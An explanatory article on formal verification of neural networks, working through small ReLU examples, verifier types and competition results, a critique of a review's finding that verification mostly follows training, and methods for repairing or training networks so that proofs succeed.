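# Verifying machine-learning systems after training and during it: the gaps a late check leaves, and proposals for training-verification loops

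## What does it mean to verify a machine-learning model?

Formal verification of a machine-learning model means using mathematical proof to determine whether the model meets a stated requirement for every input in some range. The range usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time can't prove that the model meets the requirement. Instead, a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) has to reason about the whole range at once. Formal verification began with ordinary software, where it is easier than with neural networks. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe how the avionics industry uses the tool Astrée to check C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms.

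Engineers mostly verify a model once, after training. Some researchers want to move verification into training, so that the result of a proof attempt changes what the model learns next. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on what such a proof establishes and why it takes so much computation. A network with two hidden units is enough to show both.

### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes f(A·x + b), in the notation of Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). It multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights A, adds constants b (the biases) and passes the results through an activation function f. The usual activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" when it is negative.

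Here is a network small enough to work by hand, with one input x, two hidden units and no biases:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = w1·h1 + w2·h2

With w1 = w2 = 1, one hidden unit passes on the size of x and the other outputs zero, so y = |x|. (Set w2 = −1 instead and y = x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use a two-unit network with that behaviour as the running example in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced an early verifier of the same name.)

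Training is the search for good weights. Developers collect examples with known answers and choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. Then they repeatedly shift each weight w a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. In this gradient step, w becomes w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, scales the shift.

Suppose one training example has x = 0.5 and right answer 0.4. The network outputs 0.5, so the squared error is 0.01, and the slope of that error with respect to w1 is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. With η = 0.5, w1 drops from 1 to 0.95 and the output drops from 0.5 to 0.475, which is closer to 0.4. The other weight, w2, doesn't change because h2 was off, so this step changes the network's output only for positive x. Real training repeats the step over vast numbers of examples and weights, but it still evaluates the network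 only at a finite list of points, so the network's behavior between and beyond them is a by-product.

### What a property is

A property, or specification, is a precise requirement on a model's behaviour. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form: for every input x that satisfies a condition P, the model's output f(x) must satisfy a condition Q. A single counterexample, meaning an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q, is enough to show that the model does not have the property.

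Much of what people want from a model doesn't fit this form. As Bollig points out, it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network. People can specify narrower properties. Robustness means that small changes to a given image don't change its label. A fairness property might require that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. Equivalence means that a small network gives the same answers as the large one it is meant to replace, at least on some set of inputs.

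Controllers are the most concrete examples. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the early prototype that Katz and colleagues verified consists of 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One of its properties covers an intruder that is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching, with both aircraft above stated speeds. For every combination of measurements within those limits, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

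A proof establishes only the property that was checked. A classifier can be provably robust around a photograph that it labels wrongly, which means it will keep giving the same wrong label when the picture changes slightly.

### Why testing is not enough

Bollig presents two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs and three hidden units. The first has hand-picked weights and outputs exactly the larger of its inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and its function is much less clear. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). A tester would reasonably conclude that it also outputs the larger input, with a small error.

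When the input is (−10, −10), every hidden unit in this network outputs zero, so the network's output is just the final bias of 0.07, which is off by more than ten. No number of tests on positive pairs would reveal this error. The hand-picked network handles the same input correctly.

Testing can find errors, but it can't show that there are none. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, make the same point about adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that make a network fail, often using the network's own gradients. An attack that finds no such input may have missed one, whereas a successful verification proves that there are none in the range checked.

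### Three verdicts

A verifier can return one of three verdicts: proven, violated or unknown. Most tools receive a description of a counterexample and search for an input that fits it, so they report "unsat" when the property is proven (no input fits) and "sat" when it is violated.

Two words describe how far to trust a verdict. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proven. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches "proven" or "violated". Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method and completeness as something that a tool may trade away for speed. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes fails to prove a property that is true, which they call a false alarm. (Soundness here usually means soundness in exact arithmetic. The rounding that a real computer does is a separate problem.)

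The annual competition for these tools penalizes wrong verdicts much more heavily than it rewards correct ones. A correct "proven" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Another difference between the two definite verdicts is that "violated" is easier to check, because it comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network. A "proven" verdict comes with no comparable evidence, at least under the competition's rules. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if its counterexample works.

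One entrant, SobolBox, tests models carefully but does not prove that they are free of violations. It samples inputs, uses optimisation to search for more extreme outputs from the most extreme samples, and answers "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. That range can't be wider than the true range and may be narrower, so a violation may lie just outside it. The tool's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

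### The small network, checked by hand

For the earlier example y = |x|, the property "for every x in [−1, 1], y ≤ 0.8" is obviously false, which makes it a good test of what each method can show.

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which goes by the name of interval bound propagation (IBP) when the object is a neural network. It pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time:

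- x lies in [−1, 1]
- h1 = ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]
- h2 = ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1]
- y = h1 + h2 lies in [0, 2]

The upper limit, 2, is above 0.8, so it does not prove the property. It does not show a violation either, because it does not establish that any input reaches 2. The verdict is "unknown". In fact no input reaches 2, because h1 and h2 would both have to be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores the connection between them. It is sound, because the true outputs always lie inside the computed range, but here that range is twice as wide as the true one. The same looseness gives a false alarm on "y ≤ 1.5", which is true but can't be proved from these limits.

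The exact method is to split into cases. Both hidden units here are *unstable neurons*, meaning that each can be on or off somewhere in the input range. Cut the range at x = 0 and that stops being so:

- For x in [0, 1], h1 = x and h2 = 0, so y = x, with maximum 1.
- For x in [−1, 0], h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y = −x, with maximum 1.

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear formula, so its maximum over an interval is at an endpoint. With many inputs, finding the maximum becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The true maximum here is 1, so the property is violated, and x = 1 is a counterexample. The same split proves "y ≤ 1.5", since y never exceeds 1 in either half.

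A third method, which most current tools use in some form, falls between these two. It bounds each unit with two straight lines instead of a pair of numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, gives the upper line for an unstable ReLU. If the input z runs from ℓ (negative) to u (positive), the output is at most u·(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). For the small network, this gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1.

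That is the exact answer, obtained without splitting. The lines still refer to x, so the method keeps the connection that intervals lose. The exactness owes much to the symmetry of the example; in general, the lines leave a gap around every unstable unit. For "y ≤ 0.8", even this tight limit yields only "unknown" by itself, because an upper limit above 0.8 doesn't identify an input that breaks the property.

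### Why exact answers get expensive

Two unstable neurons have four on/off combinations. In the small network, one cut dealt with all of them, because "both on" is impossible and "both off" happens only at x = 0. In general, one cut isn't enough, and n unstable neurons can mean 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues report that the straightforward encoding does lead to this exponential growth in practice. Reluplex avoids much of it by splitting a unit into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise, so many units never need splitting. Even so, Urban and Miné record running times of several hours on these networks, and over two days in one case.

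Better engineering has since reduced these times a great deal, but the underlying problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method for finding one can take exponential time on the hardest instances. Katz and colleagues gave the first argument for NP-completeness, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in it. In the original argument, the solver guesses an input and runs it through the network, but nothing limits how many digits that input might need. In Sälzer and Lange's version, the solver instead guesses whether each ReLU is on or off, which leaves a linear program solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the on/off pattern, and with a fixed number of ReLUs the whole problem takes only polynomial time.

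They also show that simplifying the network doesn't help much: the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. (Strictly, all this concerns the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the mirror-image problem and is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. In practice it is no easier.)

The difficulty of a check depends on how many neurons are unstable over the input range being checked, which can be far fewer than the total. In the small network, for example, h1 is always on and h2 is always off when x is in [0.2, 1], so plain interval arithmetic gives the exact output range, y in [0.2, 1]. A property can therefore be easy to verify on a large network if the input region is small, and infeasible to verify on a small network if the region is wide. Developers can also reduce the number of unstable neurons by training the network on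 its own bounds.

### The main kinds of verifier

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Reluplex, translate the network and the negation of the property into logical and arithmetic constraints, then search for an input that satisfies them all. Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU with a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, then uses a general optimisation package to solve the resulting problem. Bound propagation with branch and bound quickly computes limits of the kind worked out above, splits the problem wherever they are inconclusive, and repeats on the pieces.

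The last of these suits modern hardware best. Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. In the typical order of work they describe, the tool tries an attack first, because a quick counterexample makes a proof attempt unnecessary. If the attack finds nothing, the tool makes one pass of linear bounds, and only then starts to split. If time runs out before all the pieces are resolved, the verdict is "unknown", so a complete verifier with a time limit is in practice incomplete.

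α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. The runner-up, vibecheck, mixes bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, so the families are less separate than a list makes them look. (Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.) The competition's networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and the properties set for it start from changes to a single pixel, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the proofs are.

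### Where the check falls

Developers of large language models use "post-training" for the stage after a model's initial training on bulk text, when they tune it to follow instructions and behave as they want. This stage is still training, because the model's weights change throughout. *Post-training verification*, however, means verifying a model whose weights are already fixed, so for a language model it would come after the post-training stage.

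In outline, development runs like this:

| Stage | What happens | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers collect and prepare examples | do not exist yet |
| Training | Gradient steps lower the loss | change at every step |
| Verification (the usual place for a formal check) | Engineers test the trained model and try to prove properties of it | stay fixed |
| Deployment | The model runs on real inputs | stay fixed |
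| Update | Developers retrain or fine-tune the model | change again |

Guidance from the University of York follows the same order. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson define a verification stage that takes a trained model and produces a verified model and a record of the result. The stage includes both testing and formal proof. Engineers can use counterexamples to inform another round of data collection and training, but they do this after the training run is over. In a 2021 survey of the research, Urban and Miné found that most formal methods were also applied after training, with only a few aimed at data preparation or training itself.

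## Are formal methods really applied mostly after training?

Formal methods are mostly applied after training, but this varies a lot between fields. In the most recent count, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) examined 46 studies and found only two that applied formal methods before training ended. Going by their own descriptions of the studies, five would be a better count. A larger problem is that their search was very unlikely to find the research in which verification during training is most common.

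### The count

Newcomb and Ochoa's article is a systematic review, meaning they followed a written protocol for finding and selecting papers. They searched four digital libraries (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, ScienceDirect and Springer) for research published from 2020 to June 2025 and found 916 papers. They read the titles and abstracts for relevance and kept 46, including 22 from Springer.

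They then put each study into one of eight categories according to its main technique. Counting the studies they discuss under each heading gives these numbers:

| Category | Studies | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | 12 | encloses every output the network can produce |
| SMT-based verification and abstraction/refinement | 11 | searches for a counterexample with a logic solver |
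| Model checking | 9 | explores the states of a simplified model of the system |
| Runtime verification | 7 | watches the system while it runs |
| Integer programming | 4 | searches for a counterexample with an optimisation solver |
| Shielding | 1 | corrects an agent's unsafe actions |
| Control barrier functions | 1 | scores each state for safety and keeps the score above a threshold |
| Risk verification | 1 | estimates from recorded runs how severe the worst violations could be |

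Twenty-seven of the 46 studies use reachability, SMT or integer programming, the families of verifier described earlier. Five studies use Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. In this kind of work, researchers start from a network with fixed weights and ask what they can prove about it.

Newcomb and Ochoa write, "Nearly all approaches apply formal methods after model training." They name two exceptions, labeled S15 and S16, both on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. S15, by El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), checks an abstract model of several agents acting in the same environment. In S16, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a guard replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones.

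They also found that verification results rarely feed back into training. Tao and colleagues (2025), for example, built a service that checks reinforcement-learning systems against formal requirements. They suggest using the results to refine the agent but leave that for future work.

"After training" here covers both proofs before deployment and monitoring in use. Cofer and colleagues (2022) flight-tested a neural network for collision avoidance together with a monitor that evaluates the network's flight plan and can switch to a safe backup. Such monitoring is very different from proving a property of the network in advance, although both happen once the weights are fixed.

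### Counting again

The article gives no explicit rule for when a method counts as applied during training, and three more studies seem to qualify. S38, by Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber (2021), defines a contract that lists which actions a reinforcement-learning agent may take in which states. Newcomb and Ochoa describe monitors that hold the agent to this contract "during simulation and training". In S44, Adelt and colleagues (2023) use a verified shield to restrict the agent's choices. They also use statistical model checking both during training and in the final evaluation, to estimate from many simulated runs how often a property holds.

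S17, by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), is the least certain of these. It uses shields that merge when agents come close together and split when they move apart. Newcomb and Ochoa define a shield as something that works "alongside the learning agent", which suggests that these shields are active during training, but they don't say so outright in their summary of S17.

Counting all three brings the total to five of 46, so the share of studies that apply formal methods only after training falls from 96% to 89%. That is still a large majority, but all five exceptions are about reinforcement learning, which is the listed application of only eight of the 46 studies. Five of those eight therefore use formal methods while the agent is learning, and none of the other 38 clearly does.

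The difference arises because an image classifier can't hurt anyone while it trains, whereas a robot that learns by trial and error can crash on its first day. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore face a safety problem during training, which *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* explicitly addresses.

These five studies don't necessarily contain training-verification loops. In S16, S38 and S44, the researchers prove that certain actions are safe and then make the agent choose among them. The proof affects what the agent experiences, and so what it learns. But the proof covers the permitted actions, not the agent's network, so the researchers don't have to repeat it as the weights change.

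Some of the other studies do contain a loop, but it doesn't change the network's weights. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2024), for instance, verify a smaller, simplified version of a network. If the solver finds a counterexample, they try it on the original network. If it is spurious, they refine the simplified version and run the solver again.

Two more studies are hard to classify. Guissouma, Zink and Sax (2023) run several retrained models in the background in a vehicle, monitor each one against safety properties, and replace the active model when a background one proves safer or more robust. The check determines which model is used, but not what any of them learns. Guendouzi and colleagues (2025) study federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. They describe the servers, data flows and learning process as timed automata and verify that description. This formally verifies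 the training system, but not the behavior of the resulting network.

### Which papers the search could find

To appear in the search results, a paper needed a term for machine learning, a term for formal methods, either "testing" or "traditional verification", a word for safety or quality, and a term such as "safety-critical" or "mission-critical". (Newcomb and Ochoa used two shorter queries for ScienceDirect, which limits query length.) They included "testing" to find studies that compare formal methods with the usual alternative. But people usually test finished models, so authors who present formal verification as an improvement on testing probably also have finished models in mind. The search term may well have favoured studies that apply formal methods after training, which is the pattern the review found.

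Newcomb and Ochoa applied even stricter rules to the Springer results. They kept only papers whose titles contained "formal", "temporal logic", "verification", "model checking" or "runtime", which cut the number from 705 to 135. They also removed any paper that didn't mention "formal verification" or "formal methods", and excluded work on cybersecurity.

Certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, fits these rules badly. Much of it began as a defence against adversarial attacks, so a reader could reasonably classify it as security. Papers on it also tend to use other words. For example, none of the five Springer terms appears in the titles of two papers that Urban and Miné discuss, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees Against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) and *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and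 Vechev, 2020).

In any case, the search could not have found those two papers. They appeared at NeurIPS and ICLR, which, like ICML, are among the main machine-learning conferences and publish their proceedings outside the four libraries. Newcomb and Ochoa also excluded preprints, so a conference paper could not qualify through its preprint version. Eligibility therefore depended heavily on the publisher. S16 was ineligible as a 2020 preprint and became eligible when the ACM published it in 2021.

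Newcomb and Ochoa list the choice of libraries, the exclusion of preprints and the testing terms among the limitations of their review. They don't connect these limitations to their finding about training, but the effect could be large. If the search had also found forty papers on certified training, to pick an arbitrary number, the share of studies that verify only after training would have been 48% instead of 89%. But a wider search would also have found more verifiers for trained networks, because researchers publish many of those at the same conferences, so it isn't clear what a complete count would show.

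### What other surveys found

Urban and Miné had already noted the same pattern in their 2021 survey, which covers both machine-learning and verification conferences. The survey isn't a systematic review, so it has no count to compare with the 46, and it came out near the start of the period that Newcomb and Ochoa cover. But it shows that the pattern wasn't just an artefact of Newcomb and Ochoa's search.

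All the formal methods for training that Urban and Miné found were aimed at robustness. They knew of no work that pursued wider verification goals during training, and they called for some. They suggested, for example, verifying how a model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs changes as it learns, or working out constraints on training that would force the final model to have a given property.

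Verifying a trained network and training a verifiable one already overlapped by then. Urban and Miné discuss the bounds developed by Wong and Kolter, and separately by Raghunathan and colleagues, first as ways to verify a network and later as ways to train one. They also describe a verification method for recurrent networks that starts by training an equally good network that is easier to verify. They list it under methods for trained models, so a count based on headings would miss that it includes training.

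A newer survey, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), organises methods for checking a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Its scope is deliberately limited to post-training verification, so it is not further evidence that most verification happens after training. It does show that checking finished policies is an active field with many tools.

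Marzari and colleagues discuss five open problems at length: policies with memory, teams of agents, uncertain environments, rare failures over long periods, and newer architectures such as transformers. Moving verification into training isn't one of them. They come closest to it when they discuss methods that map all the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. A developer could use such a map to collect more data or continue training where the policy fails.

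### Why the check usually comes late

Computing those maps exactly can be slow. Marzari and colleagues report that on one collision-avoidance task an exact method took 6,352 seconds, about an hour and three quarters, to map the unsafe region completely. A faster method covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, but it gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Waiting for the exact method is acceptable once, at the end of a project, but not at each of the thousands of steps in a training run.

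Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) write in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that researchers usually verify neural-network controllers after training because verification takes so much computation, but that verification during training is common for networks in isolation, such as image classifiers. Their claim about controllers deserves a little caution, because they propose to fill this gap and so have some incentive to make it look large, and they cite eleven papers that try to build guarantees into controllers. Their claim about classifiers is easier to believe because it works against that incentive.

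Chaudhury and colleagues' own experiments show how training can include verification when the network is small and the verifier is fast. In one of them, a controller with 64 hidden neurons steers a simulated vehicle past two obstacles. At each training iteration, a bound-propagation method computes limits on where the vehicle could be at each of the next 24 time steps, and the loss depends on those limits. They ran this for 20,000 epochs, which would have been far too slow with an exact solver.

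Classifiers and controllers also differ in what has to be proved. For a classifier, robustness concerns one pass through the network. A controller's output changes the situation it faces next, so a proof has to follow the controller and its environment together over many steps, and any looseness in the bounds can accumulate. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

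Even a check that takes little compute is of limited use to training if nobody knows how to respond to a failure. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which developers return to data collection or training when a model fails verification, but it offers no general method for deciding what to change and lists finding one as an open challenge.

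Ashmore and colleagues take their example of a useful failure report from testing. Researchers alter images, record the ones a model gets wrong along with features such as the type of car and the surroundings, and look for a pattern. They might learn that the model misses white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads, and then know which pictures to collect. A formal verifier that checks robustness might instead return a picture in which many pixels have changed slightly. In 2019, Ashmore's team concluded that such counterexamples were hard to understand and couldn't guide improvements to the model. Later work on retraining has made more use of counterexamples, but this difficulty helps explain how verification ended up as a final check even in a lifecycle that let developers return to earlier stages.

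### What the standards ask for

Counts of research papers are only indirect evidence about what engineers do. Newcomb and Ochoa note that many of the studies used small, specialised benchmarks and had no real-world validation. Safety standards are a little closer to practice, although few address machine learning.

In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 conference paper, Fink, Adiego and colleagues say that three documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. By contrast, IEC 61511, the current functional-safety standard for the process industry, does not cover the use of neural networks for safety functions.

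A recommendation to use formal methods doesn't settle when to use them. In the requirements workflow that Fink and colleagues attribute to the three documents, a safety engineer sets high-level requirements based on a risk analysis, a control engineer turns them into a concrete specification, and a formal methods expert encodes that specification for a verification tool. Fink and colleagues note that this often takes several rounds. The team revises the specification in those rounds, so this is not a training-verification loop either.

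Fink and colleagues place verification just before deployment in their pipeline for the field. They assume a fully trained network and, for lack of space, leave out methods that make a network safer through training or retraining. This is one group's choice and does not show that the standards require verification to come after training.

Urban and Miné explain that under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers who verify a program's source code can't assume that the result also holds for the compiled program unless they have certified the compilation as well. The compiled program is the one that runs on the aircraft. If regulators applied the same principle to neural networks, they would want evidence about the final weights, however much verification had taken place during training. Developers could still verify during training to make that last check easier to pass.

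### Where the pattern holds

The claim that formal methods are applied mostly after training holds best for safety-engineering research on networks that learn from fixed data, and for neural-network controllers. Newcomb and Ochoa's sample strongly supports the claim for safety-engineering research, since none of their 38 studies outside reinforcement learning is a clear exception. Chaudhury and colleagues, who work on controllers, make the same observation about their own field.

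In reinforcement learning, researchers often use a formal model to restrict what an agent may do while it learns, but they usually try to prove properties of its network only after training. The claim that formal methods are applied mostly after training is therefore misleading for safety during exploration but fairly accurate for verification of the policy itself.

Formal methods are not applied mostly after training for image classifiers, at least when the property is robustness, because researchers commonly compute bounds during training. These bounds, used in the loss, cover only the training inputs, so a developer who wants a guarantee around any other input still has to run a verifier on the finished network.

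There is hardly a pattern yet in when formal methods are applied to large language models. Newcomb and Ochoa searched for "large language model" and "transformer", among other terms, and the only chatbot study they kept, by Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi (2023), places a monitor outside the chatbot to check that the conversation follows a fixed protocol.

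## What does a check after training leave uncovered?

A check after training can find a fault without removing it, and it often ends with no verdict at all. Both are reasons to bring verification forward. But the argument for an earlier check combines several claims, and they need separate tests:

- A "violated" verdict changes nothing in the model.
- "Unknown" verdicts are common because ordinary training produces networks that are hard to verify.
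- A proof covers only one set of weights.
- A model can cause harm during training, before any final check.
- A proof is only as good as the property and the description of the environment that go into it.

Chaudhury and colleagues make the core argument, that a check after training may not produce a proof. If a trained policy violates its specification, no sound verifier can prove that it complies. If it does comply, a fast verifier's bounds may still be too loose to prove it. The claim about properties and environments is also true, but it isn't a reason to check earlier.

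### A violation leaves the fault in place

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, is a good test case because researchers have checked the same networks for years. Its developers first used a lookup table that gives an advisory for each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so they looked at replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each can advise "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

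Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Some properties applied to only one network and others to most of them, so there were 171 checks in total. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The proofs were slow. For one property, 41 proofs took about four and a half days altogether.

One of the counterexamples exposed a real fault in the network. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would deal with it, but Reluplex itself could supply only the one bad input.

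The benchmark version of these networks has never changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an ACAS Xu benchmark with the original ten properties and 45 networks. It now contains 186 checks, because the organisers test four of the properties on every network. Each check has a limit of 116 seconds, as it did in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), whereas some of the original checks ran for days. The organisers need a fixed test for verifiers, so they have no reason to correct the networks. Even so, the benchmark illustrates the claim, because verifiers have improved greatly since 2017 while the faulty network has kept its fault.

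#### Retraining and repair

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes several drawbacks of retraining, the obvious response to a violation. The original training data may be private or lost. Retraining can also introduce new faults by changing the network's behaviour where it was correct. Fine-tuning on the faulty inputs alone takes less computation, but it makes the network more likely to forget what it learned from the larger dataset, an effect the paper calls drawdown. If retraining or fine-tuning fails, the developer can't tell whether there is no solution or whether a different learning rate would have found one.

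Their alternative is to calculate the smallest change to one layer's weights that provably removes the fault. The small network from earlier, y = |x|, shows the idea, since it violates the property "y ≤ 0.8 for every x from −1 to 1". Its output is a straight line on each side of 0, whatever the output weights w1 and w2 are, so the property holds everywhere if it holds at −1, 0 and 1:

- At x = 1, the output is w1, so w1 ≤ 0.8.
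- At x = −1, the output is w2, so w2 ≤ 0.8.
- At x = 0, the output is 0 whatever the weights are.

The smallest repair lowers both weights to 0.8. The network then computes 0.8·|x|, which never exceeds 0.8 in this range, so the repair comes with a proof. But it also lowers the output at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.4, although that output was correct.

This example changes the output layer, which is the easy case. Changing a weight in a hidden layer usually changes the slope of the output and also moves the point at which a unit switches on. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, doubling a single weight moves such a point from x = 1 to x = 0.5. They avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the repair changes only the other copy, which calculates the values. Because the on/off pattern stays fixed, the output depends linearly on the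 weights of any one layer, and a linear program can find the smallest change that works. If no change to that layer would work, the linear program can show that too, which gradient descent can't do.

The repair therefore preserves the boundaries between the network's linear regions and changes the weights as little as possible, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change in the network's answers. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their repairs avoid significant drawdown in experiments, but their proof doesn't cover this. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents a competing method called REASSURE and measures the damage by counting the correct linear regions that a repair makes incorrect.

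The dimension of the input region also limits repair. To repair infinitely many inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur first have to find every linear region of the network that contains any of them, which they can do quickly only for one- or two-dimensional sets. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked let several of them vary. Repairing a two-dimensional slice of such a region proves nothing about the rest of it.

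#### Repairing a controller

Repair is harder when a model controls something, because the bad decision may come many steps before the violation. If a car is already going too fast to stop before an obstacle, changing its next action won't prevent the crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by working backwards from a failed proof.

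ReachECO is for controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each cell. A verifier calculates which states the system could reach at each step. If some of them lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action that would keep the system safe. If there isn't one, it searches earlier steps, one at a time, until it finds a safe continuation or reaches the starting states. It then checks that the changes are compatible, since two failures might require different actions in the same cell.

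Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair unsafe controllers on three benchmarks. The repair leaves the controller's action in all other cells unchanged, which is a much stronger guarantee than a small change in weights would give. The vehicle's path can still change a lot, because one different action leads to different states afterwards. ReachECO therefore has to resume verification from the earliest step the repair affects. It can also return "unknown".

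ReachECO is close to being a training-verification loop. It uses a formal result to change the controller, then verifies the new version. But it makes the change by editing actions directly instead of learning from data, which is possible only because the controller has a simple structure.

#### Leaving the network alone

ACAS Xu can also be fixed without changing the network, because the lookup table still exists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design in which engineers keep the table's entries for every region where they can't confirm that the network meets its specification, whether the verdict was a violation or "unknown". The system checks these entries first and uses the network only for inputs they don't cover. The combined system provably agrees with the table everywhere. In an earlier study of the design, the stored entries took up less memory than the network.

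Most models have no trusted table to fall back on. Still, a violation found after training may be easier to repair than the argument for earlier checks suggests, at least if the fault affects a small region that can be patched. If a model breaks its property over much of the input range, a patch has to change so much that retraining is probably better, and it makes sense to use the verifier's results in that training. An earlier check doesn't guarantee success either. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that their method adds penalties to the loss, so the trained controller may still break its specification.

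### Ordinary training makes proofs harder

Some "unknown" verdicts result from the verifier's limitations, and a better verifier or a longer time limit will resolve them. But two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark made with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are unstable. Its developers use it to make older competition problems harder, including some from ACAS Xu.

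An ordinary loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it doesn't favor networks that are easier to verify. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that does. For each training image, the method searches for a slightly altered version that makes the hidden units behave as differently as possible, then penalizes the difference. Ideally, the penalty would count the units that switch between on and off, but a count has no useful gradient. The method instead compares the two sets of values in each layer by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Over time, more units stay on or stay off for all the images near a training example, so the verifier has fewer cases to check.

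#### More proofs on photographs

Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 180 seconds per image to prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. These are the results for 200 images and a network with about 165,000 parameters. The two consistency rows come from different settings of the same method, one of which gives up more accuracy than the other:

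| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images proven | Average time per image | Stable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 1 of 200 | 49.6 s | 5.3% |
| With the consistency penalty, higher accuracy | 75.0% | 66 of 200 | 54.4 s | 46.3% |
| With the consistency penalty, lower accuracy | 69.0% | 92 of 200 | 27.3 s | 77.6% |

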